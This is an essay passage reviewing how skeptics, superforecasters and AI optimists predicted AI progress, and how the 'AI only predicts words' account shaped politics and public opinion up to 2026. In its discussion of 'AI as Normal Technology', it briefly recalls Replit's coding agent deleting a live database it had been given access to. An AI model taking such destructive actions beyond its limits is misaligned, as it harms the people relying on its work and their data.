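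At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, scored the same list and gave him 3.25 out of seven. He gave full marks for price wars and hallucinations, and 0.8 for the lack of a lasting advantage. He gave 0.35 for the number of models at GPT-4's level, because he found more than 20, and 0.1 for profits, because Nvidia was making so much money. He gave nothing for adoption, which he thought was among the fastest in American history, and nothing for "no massive advance", because 2024 was the year of reasoning models.

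Marcus called Habryka's criticism uncharitable. He said he had chosen GPT-5 as his yardstick when nearly everybody thought it was imminent, and it had not appeared. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving within the year at 76%, which supports him. But Habryka was also right that o3 was a major advance, whatever its name, and Marcus missed this development, which mattered more than the GPT-5 release date he forecast correctly. They also disagreed about adoption, partly because Habryka counted companies that were trying AI as "modest lasting corporate adoption", while Marcus counted only those that had got lasting value from it.

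In a much larger exercise, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Specific technical criticisms did best, especially those about security weaknesses. In a discussion with readers, reproduced on frontpage, davegoldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were scored as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were scored as contradicted. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall also did badly, and Marcus made them more often as the evidence against them grew.

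Individual verdicts in this dataset deserve little trust, because no person checked them and Claude's are stored without reasons or sources. The author conceded that using a language model to judge claims about language models is circular, and had no real solution. Many of the claims are also too trivial or vague to count as forecasts. One reader picked out "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a comment on a generated picture. Including hundreds of such statements makes the overall score look more accurate without testing foresight. The contrast between technical criticisms and financial predictions is more believable than that score, because it matches what people found when they checked smaller sets by hand.

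### A bet about pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor that tested one skeptical argument. Image generators at the time often mixed up the parts of a request. For example, a generator asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth might put the key in her hand. Alexander bet that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of five such scenes right, with ten tries at each.

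He claimed victory after only three months, using Google's Imagen. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that his scoring was too generous. In 2025 a new image generator in ChatGPT produced all five scenes correctly, and Vitor conceded.

Alexander had made the bet partly because later versions of GPT had fixed most of the errors on Marcus's lists. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. He may be right about how models work, but if they can improve on individual examples while the problem remains, the problem is a poor basis for forecasting which tasks will still be too hard in three years. Alexander's win doesn't prove that scale alone fixes errors either, since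 the successful generator also differed from the 2022 models in design.

### Ed Zitron and the business of AI

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, predicts that the AI industry will collapse. His main argument is that AI companies spend too much and earn too little, which could be true even if their models had real understanding. He has also supported this argument by saying that the models had stopped improving.

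The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in 2026. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found him wrong on nearly every prediction that had come due. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with the growth in the companies' revenue:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
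|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million users by the end of 2025. He argued in 2024 that hallucinations would not get better and that developers were running out of training data. In January 2026 he said models were basically the same as a year earlier.

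Luu objected to Zitron's confidence as much as to his errors. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If Google reaches its target for Gemini, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, while one who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1. Zitron did not state probabilities, but his language implied something like 0.1%.

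The audit also has weaknesses. Luu had ChatGPT suggest the predictions, then read the posts and removed the predictions nobody could test, so another auditor might have chosen differently. He plainly dislikes Zitron's writing, and he expected his post to contain errors. But he did correct some errors in Zitron's favour. Critics had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, when he had actually said it would collapse or raise much more money, which it did. Luu left that prediction out because it could hardly fail.

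Luu had earlier applied similar methods to optimists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of a large set of his predictions came true, but Luu put the figure at 7%. Zitron's central prediction has not yet been resolved. If AI companies go bankrupt in 2028, he will have been right about something important, although Luu notes that the models would still exist and people would still use them.

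### What other forecasters expected

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so skeptics' errors there may not have been unusual. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% for June 2022, but Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific text, scored 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

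The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a robustness benchmark, which measures how well an image classifier copes with pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it. They expected about 70%, and the best system managed about 67%. This is only one test of reliability, but the forecasters had no particular stake in the argument, so their overestimate suggests that skeptics who stressed the unreliability of AI systems had identified a real weakness.

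The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and experts, including specialists in AI. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.3% chance and the median expert 8.6%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at that standard. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

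People who worry about AI catastrophe did only a little better on this question. Two safety researchers estimated the chance of the same milestone in early 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16% and Paul Christiano put it below 8%. The institute also found little relation between participants' accuracy on questions that had already been settled and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe about the largest risks.

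In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers who expected slower progress for reasons unrelated to imitation, offered to bet that AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones before 2026. The milestones included scores above 80% on every MMLU task and above 90% on MATH. By February 2025, traders on the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

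Newer panels have erred in both directions. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to take until 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Forecasters in a survey about AI in 2025 overestimated progress on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest.

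Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes AI catastrophe seriously, took part in that survey and reviewed her answers on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. Her largest error was underestimating the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to be $17 billion by December 2025. It was about $30.5 billion, though part of the gap may come from a starting figure that was too low.

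Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also look slightly too cautious in places. She expected the best model to succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" reported in November that the figure was up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. She gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that was fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. Given this autumn's proofs, that has almost certainly happened.

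### Forecasts that were too early

Forecasts that overestimated AI are just as easy to find. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images. AI did become good at that, but radiologists also talk to patients and doctors, plan treatment and take responsibility for mistakes.

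Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (Marcus) describes how Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this and a businessman raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not accept. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates his forecast "mostly false" but hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. It also lists a programmer, Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

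In the same review, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. Less than eleven months after the deadline, another company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Anyone who had concluded from the failed prediction that such a result was decades away would have been much further off than McLau was.

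In early 2025, companies also promised agents that would do ordinary office work. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a menu on a property website. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind such agents would never deliver what companies had promised. Marcus was right about 2025, but one year of failure is little evidence that the technology will never deliver.

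By December 2025, "bearish AGI timelines" had come into fashion, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeover, said his own timelines had lengthened. Forecasters on both sides seem to give too much weight to the previous few months.

### Errors by type of claim

Sorting the forecasts by subject explains more than sorting the forecasters into optimists and skeptics:

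| Type of claim | Skeptics | Other forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark ability | Expected a wall, or no further improvement | Far too low on mathematics in 2021–22; somewhat too high for 2025 | Rapid progress, fastest in mathematics and programming |
| Reliability | Expected invented facts and odd errors to continue | Slightly too optimistic on the robustness test | Errors became rarer but continued |
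| Adoption | Expected modest use by companies and the public | Hinton expected radiologists to become unnecessary within years | Use spread very fast, while AI replaced few workers by the end of 2025 |
| Profit | Expected little profit and falling valuations | Cotra expected little more than half the actual revenue | Revenue and valuations soared, but model developers made little or no profit in 2025 |

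Skeptics made their worst errors about what AI would be able to do, and forecast best how unreliable it would be. This is partly because one success disproves a prediction that AI will not do a task, whereas a prediction that AI will go on making mistakes holds as long as any system makes one. A fairer test of reliability would use forecasts with a date and a number, such as the share of legal citations that a model invents. Few skeptics have offered such numbers. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who dismissed fears of malicious AI, has come closer than most. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them publicly every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks) was his seventh update.

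Adoption and profit are easy to confuse with ability. Hundreds of millions of people can use a service that loses money, and a model can pass medical exams without replacing any doctors. Marcus was right that developers would make little profit, but admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding the losses. Hinton was roughly right about what software would be able to do, but wrong about how it would affect employment.

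### Why old failures keep misleading people

In October 2021, Sam Bowman's *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* described one cause of underestimates, a problem he called underclaiming. Researchers find that a model fails a test, and a later model passes it, often without anyone writing a paper about the improvement. Other authors keep citing the old failure as though it applied to current systems. Readers then get a false picture of the field, even if each citation is accurate about the model tested.

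Bowman's main example was a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Those systems predated large pretrained language models, which were much harder to fool this way, but authors still cited the result as evidence about the technology in general.

Bowman thought this mattered for two reasons. The first was the loss of trust that Gyges later described, which would also weaken experts' warnings about real faults. The second was that policymakers who believe AI is weak will not prepare for what stronger systems could do, whether that is a harm already seen today, such as unfair decisions, or a catastrophe, such as loss of control.

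The problem has become worse as models have improved faster. In April 2025 Ernest Davis and Marcus published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". Three months later they were writing about the olympiad gold medals (Davis, *Writings for a general audience*). The April article could have been accurate when it appeared and still have misled anyone who relied on it in August. An academic paper can take a year to reach print, and by then companies may have replaced every model it discusses.

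Reliance on outdated failures cannot explain every forecasting error, because Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong despite knowing the current scores. They seem to have expected progress to continue at its usual pace and given too little weight to new training methods. Audiences also reward certainty. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that provocative positions attract followers until the position becomes "an identity, a personal brand". The same incentive applies equally to people who announce AGI every year.

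### How much the imitation claim was to blame

The imitation claim caused some of the errors, because forecasters treated a theory of what models are as a limit on what models could do. Bender and Koller's prediction about simple sums followed directly from their view that a system trained on text cannot learn meaning. Marcus expected problems with reasoning to last longer than they did because he believed that models lack a proper picture of the world.

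The claim that AI merely imitates cannot be the main cause of the skeptics' forecasting errors, because people who did not rely on it made similar ones. The superforecasters shared no theory of language, yet the 2.3% chance they gave AI of winning an olympiad gold medal was as inaccurate as most of the skeptics' forecasts. Barnett and Besiroglu expected slow progress without denying that machines could understand. Zitron's errors were mostly about revenue and users. The skeptics' public arguments might have influenced the superforecasters, but nobody has shown this, and caution about new technology is also a plausible explanation.

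The claim that AI merely imitates may have helped skeptics predict how reliable models would be. Someone who thinks a model produces what sounds right, without checking whether it is true, will expect it to invent legal cases and scientific references. Marcus expected this, and such errors have continued through several generations of models. But he was wrong to infer from unreliable performance that the method was close to its limit, because a system can make absurd mistakes and still improve quickly.

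Skeptics' forecasts were most accurate about how reliable AI would be and least accurate about whether it could do a task at all. This difference matters more for safety than their overall score. An employer who wants to replace an accountant needs a system that is right nearly every time, so unreliability slows adoption. But a criminal trying to break into a network can use a system that fails a hundred times if it succeeds once.

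## The word-prediction account in politics and public opinion

By 2025 general magazines were publishing the claim that AI only predicts the next word, often as a reason to doubt that AI would change much. A prominent example is Tyler Austin Harper's essay *What happens when people don't understand how AI works*, published in *The Atlantic* on June 6, 2025. Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they write by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Like Weizenbaum, he worried about people who mistake a machine's mimicry for thought and feeling. But according to The Argument, he later promoted the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI would soon transform employment. The essay is much weaker as an argument about jobs, because an employer deciding whether to replace a copywriter will consider the quality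 and price of the copy.

Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's reply, called such statements "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for misleading claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely outright false. Her reply also has weak points. She wrote that almost all of a model's intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which base models could already solve many of the test problems. She also argued that a system limited to likely text could not write deliberately surprising text on request, but it could, because surprising text is likely to follow such a request.

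Piper had better evidence in what Claude had done for her, which nobody would expect from Harper's description. While she was drafting the article, Claude installed GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes. In another tab it was modifying a video game, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message and fixed the fault.

### The claim in left-wing and conservative magazines

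In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that the word-prediction account had become the standard view among left-wing intellectuals. He quoted four magazines. *The Nation* compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. *The New Republic* wrote that chatbots "simply 'predict' the next word" and cannot think. *The New York Review of Books* called them plagiarists, and *n+1* said they offered "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgment. He also quoted the novelist Cory Doctorow, who had called AI "just a word guessing program", and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes.

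Four quotations can't show what a whole political movement believes, and they don't all make the same claim. *n+1* granted that the models are very powerful at something. It also claimed in the fall of 2025 that AI progress was already slowing with GPT-5 and "will stall". That was wrong, and a year later METR found that the length of the software tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

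Kagan-Kans makes a better point about how the claim changed as it spread. Bender's octopus argument was about what is possible in principle, so better performance would not change her mind. He says people who repeat the phrase third-hand think they are describing what AI can do. He compares them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, a figure that is correct but doesn't measure how much heat the gas absorbs.

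Bender and Alex Hanna made the popular case at length in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which calls AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They predict that AI will not replace people's jobs but will make those jobs "a lot shittier". Doctorow says both that employers will replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work, which Kagan-Kans finds contradictory. But both claims can be true, because a company can save money by giving customers worse service, especially if they can't easily go elsewhere. Finding out whether this is happening means looking at particular trades, since it can't be inferred from how models generate text.

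Bender also suggests saying "mathy maths" instead of "AI", so that asking whether it understands sounds ridiculous. Kagan-Kans replies that it is still sensible to ask whether mathy maths can help people make better decisions, and that it almost certainly can.

This kind of argument appears on the right as well as the left. In *Demystifying AI* (2023), published in the conservative magazine The American Mind, the AI researcher Arlie Coles mocked journalists for treating ChatGPT as unknowable. Mind Matters' *Do AI Developers Really Not Know What They're Making?* (2023) presented her essay as an answer to "the doomsdayers". The Today in Tabs newsletter *A.I. Isn't People* (2026) likewise insisted that humanity understands language models "perfectly well", since a programmer had written a working one in 200 lines of code. This confuses the program that trains a model with what the model learns.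 Anthropic's researchers had all of Claude's code but still guessed wrong about how it plans a rhyme.

Some people on the left also take the largest risks seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned about AI repeatedly, and the socialist magazine *Jacobin* ran a cover story on capitalism and the risk of extinction. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* reports that the writer's left-wing friends like to say capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and calls this "not exactly reassuring".

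### The reply that power is the problem

Brian Merchant, a technology and labour journalist, answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often succeeded in opposing data centres, and that the public cheered the 2023 actors' and screenwriters' strikes, which were partly over AI. These campaigns are about wages, electricity and consent, and do not depend on any theory of what a model understands. Other progressives were less satisfied. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, thought the left could still define the issue but needed to "get our story straight".

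Eryk Salvaggio, who has defended the "stochastic parrots" definition, also treats power as the main concern. In his year-end review, *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (December 6, 2026), he praises the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for recognizing AI as "a tool of power consolidation". He accuses companies about to go public of raising their valuations with stories that their product could destroy all life. He quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who argues that specific accusations from critics like Timnit Gebru worry the industry's owners more than prophecies of extinction do, because the prophecies make the product seem more impressive.

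Roy may be right about the effect on investors, but the prophecies could be true or false either way. Her argument also assumes that a company's value will depend on how sophisticated, and even how lethal, its models are. The danger from concentrated power therefore grows as AI becomes more capable, while the claim that AI is a con becomes harder to believe. People on the left often make both arguments, although the two are in tension. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman raised this difficulty with Merchant, saying that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology fails, the problem will probably resolve itself fairly quickly.

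One answer is that bad technology can do lasting damage. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opened another interview with Merchant by suggesting that AI could "remake the world" even if it works rather badly. For an example from war, Salvaggio's review cites Kevin Baker's essay on Maven, a system used to select targets for the strikes that killed more than 120 children at an Iranian school. In the days after the strikes, journalists asked whether Claude was to blame. Baker objects that the phrase "AI error" makes the killing seem like something a better algorithm could have prevented. Gebru and Mitchell had the same worry about misplaced blame during the LaMDA affair, and it applies whether or not the software understood anything.

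### GPT-5 and the White House

The writers at *n+1* were not alone in seeing GPT-5 as a sign of slowing progress. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, to widespread disappointment. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his post, which gives these main reasons:

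- The leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, so no single AI was improving itself and leaving the rest behind.
- Models were specializing in different things instead of becoming all-knowing.
- People still had to prompt the models heavily and check their work, so predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

None of these reasons is the claim that AI merely imitates. Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in the models and never denied that they understand. He came closest to the imitation claim when he wrote that the models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", which resembles the premise that an imitator has no goals. But Bostrom and Russell worry about machines that pursue badly chosen goals, regardless of who chose them.

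His first reason was fair evidence that no runaway self-improvement had begun by August 2025 but poor evidence about later years, and he conceded that the situation could change. Competition between several companies also doesn't prevent one company's system from going wrong, and it may make all of them hurry. Like Salvaggio, Sacks feared concentrated power. He thought five competing American companies protected against it, while AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats the power of the largest technology firms as the central problem.

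Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further. He is quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* as saying that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This repeated the earlier charge of distraction, but now it came from a government that wanted to speed AI up. The evidence that the idea had been proven wrong was very weak. A commentator quoted in the same post replied that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model, when it also had a system that had just won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's existing trend, and warned that people like Sacks might feel a false sense of security.

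The imitation claim may have affected policy indirectly, through disappointment with GPT-5. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall and quoted Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said "it didn't work". Marcus's expectations rest partly on the view that language models lack real comprehension. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the article in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, doubted that the disappointment had changed any policy and concluded that GPT-5 was only "the latest talking point". The administration had already made its deal to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates and was defining the AI race as a contest for market share.

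In 2026 the US government treated AI as very powerful while mostly avoiding binding rules. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would require outside tests and let the government block risky training. But Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

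The government also fought Anthropic in court over control of its models. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation in September. Both sides assumed that Claude is useful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Slow adoption as a separate argument

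In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of "AI denialism". Some articles say that AI is incompetent, some that it is only a stochastic parrot, and some that its economic impact will be small. Mounk accepts that models predict the next word but thinks this doesn't settle how much impact they will have, because a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it does it. He is right about that, but "denialism" is an unfair name for doubts about economic impact, since someone can consider a technology very capable and still expect its effects to be slow.

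Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument of this kind in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguished between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields like medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are strict.

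Their argument against loss of control also rests on gradual adoption. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is reasonable if organizations extend trust step by step, but competition may tempt them to skip steps. The software investor had given Replit's agent access to live data when it deleted the database. Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals, who don't need a hospital or a regulator to approve their tools.

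In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The year's advances undermined *n+1*'s forecast but not this view, which never depended on AI remaining weak.

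The argument is not a reason to relax, either. Narayanan told Fortune that technology has generally led to good outcomes, but only because many people worried about the dangers and regulation came in time. Mounk shares much of the economic reasoning. He attributes AI's small effect on medicine so far to strict regulation and the influence of doctors, but he thinks it would be foolish to expect such barriers to last forever.

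A third position is closer to the imitation claim. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have learned. On this view, models have no minds of their own but can still be important, as print was when it helped to cause religious wars. The comparison fits chatbots that answer questions, but it fits agents less well because they can run for hours by themselves, which no library or printing press could do.

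### What the public believes and fears

The word-prediction account is less popular with the public than with magazine writers. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. When asked what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question, they chose as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
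| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction. Mishra suspects that the database idea leads people to trust chatbots too much, which is plausible, though he did not test it. The database idea is also partly right about current chatbots, since many search the web before they answer. None of the survey's options described the machine as thinking, so the survey cannot measure how many people believe that it does. In another survey, reported in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), 49% of people who use language models considered the models smarter than themselves.

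Most Americans are worried about AI, whatever they think it is doing. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A June poll by Pew, reported by Good Morning America, found that 63% thought it was developing too quickly, 19% at the right pace and 2% too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked different questions and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

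The Quinnipiac poll doesn't show that 73% expect a catastrophe, since a person can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a risk of one in a hundred. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey with stronger wording, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two questions differ too much to show a trend.

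This worry probably doesn't come mainly from science fiction. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the most common answer to what comes to mind first was chatbots, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI.

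### Whether the belief changes the worry

Nobody seems to have measured whether telling people that AI only predicts words makes them worry less, or about different things. The published results of these polls don't show how respondents' answers about word prediction relate to their answers about catastrophe. Several experiments test related but somewhat different ideas.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of describing AI in human terms. Between January and May 2026, the researchers surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. Half the readers on each topic got a version with human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think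 and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Readers of the articles about danger became more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were also about 37 times as likely if these readers' confidence in safety testing had changed as if it had not, but the articles did not clearly change how much they feared losing control.

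The 2026 experiment is evidence against a large immediate effect of vocabulary. It agrees with a 2024 study co-written by Bender, which found that human-like descriptions did not change trust in AI products overall. But the experiment's plain texts did not include the claims that AI *only* predicts words or that it understands nothing. The experiment also can't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading such phrases.

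Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, changing what they believed about a particular AI by describing it as autonomous, as able to feel, as both or as neither. Describing it as able to feel did more to raise concern for AI's moral treatment, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. This evidence suggests that persuading people that AI feels nothing would do less to reduce their sense of threat than persuading them that it cannot act by itself. Describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on the policies people wanted, even though it made AI seem more threatening.

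Knowing how a model works may also change how people react to its nonsensical replies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Amon Rapp and colleagues in which people with a computing background or long experience of language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the model acting on its own, which led to a general fear of AI. The comparison suggests that a mechanical explanation could reduce fear, but knowledge was not randomly assigned, and the experienced users differed from the novices in many other ways.

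Metaphors are linked to attitudes too. *From tools to thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from the public and found that the perceptions behind them predicted people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the attitudes, since someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust AI companies.

Kempt and Lavie argue that the parrot image may reduce demand for regulation by making people underestimate AI. Kagan-Kans similarly argues that people on the left who think AI is fake see nothing to do except expose it and wait for the bubble to burst. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of the effect. The polls show broad support for regulation despite the metaphor, though support might have been higher without it.

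The metaphor may have more influence on which rules people want. The rules Bender proposed to Congress, such as disclosure of synthetic media, would make sense even if models never improved. Someone who expects models to become far more capable has more reason to want tests before release or limits on training. An experiment could check this by randomly assigning people to read the word-prediction account, a fuller explanation that includes reinforcement learning, or an unrelated text, and then asking how strongly they support each kind of rule.
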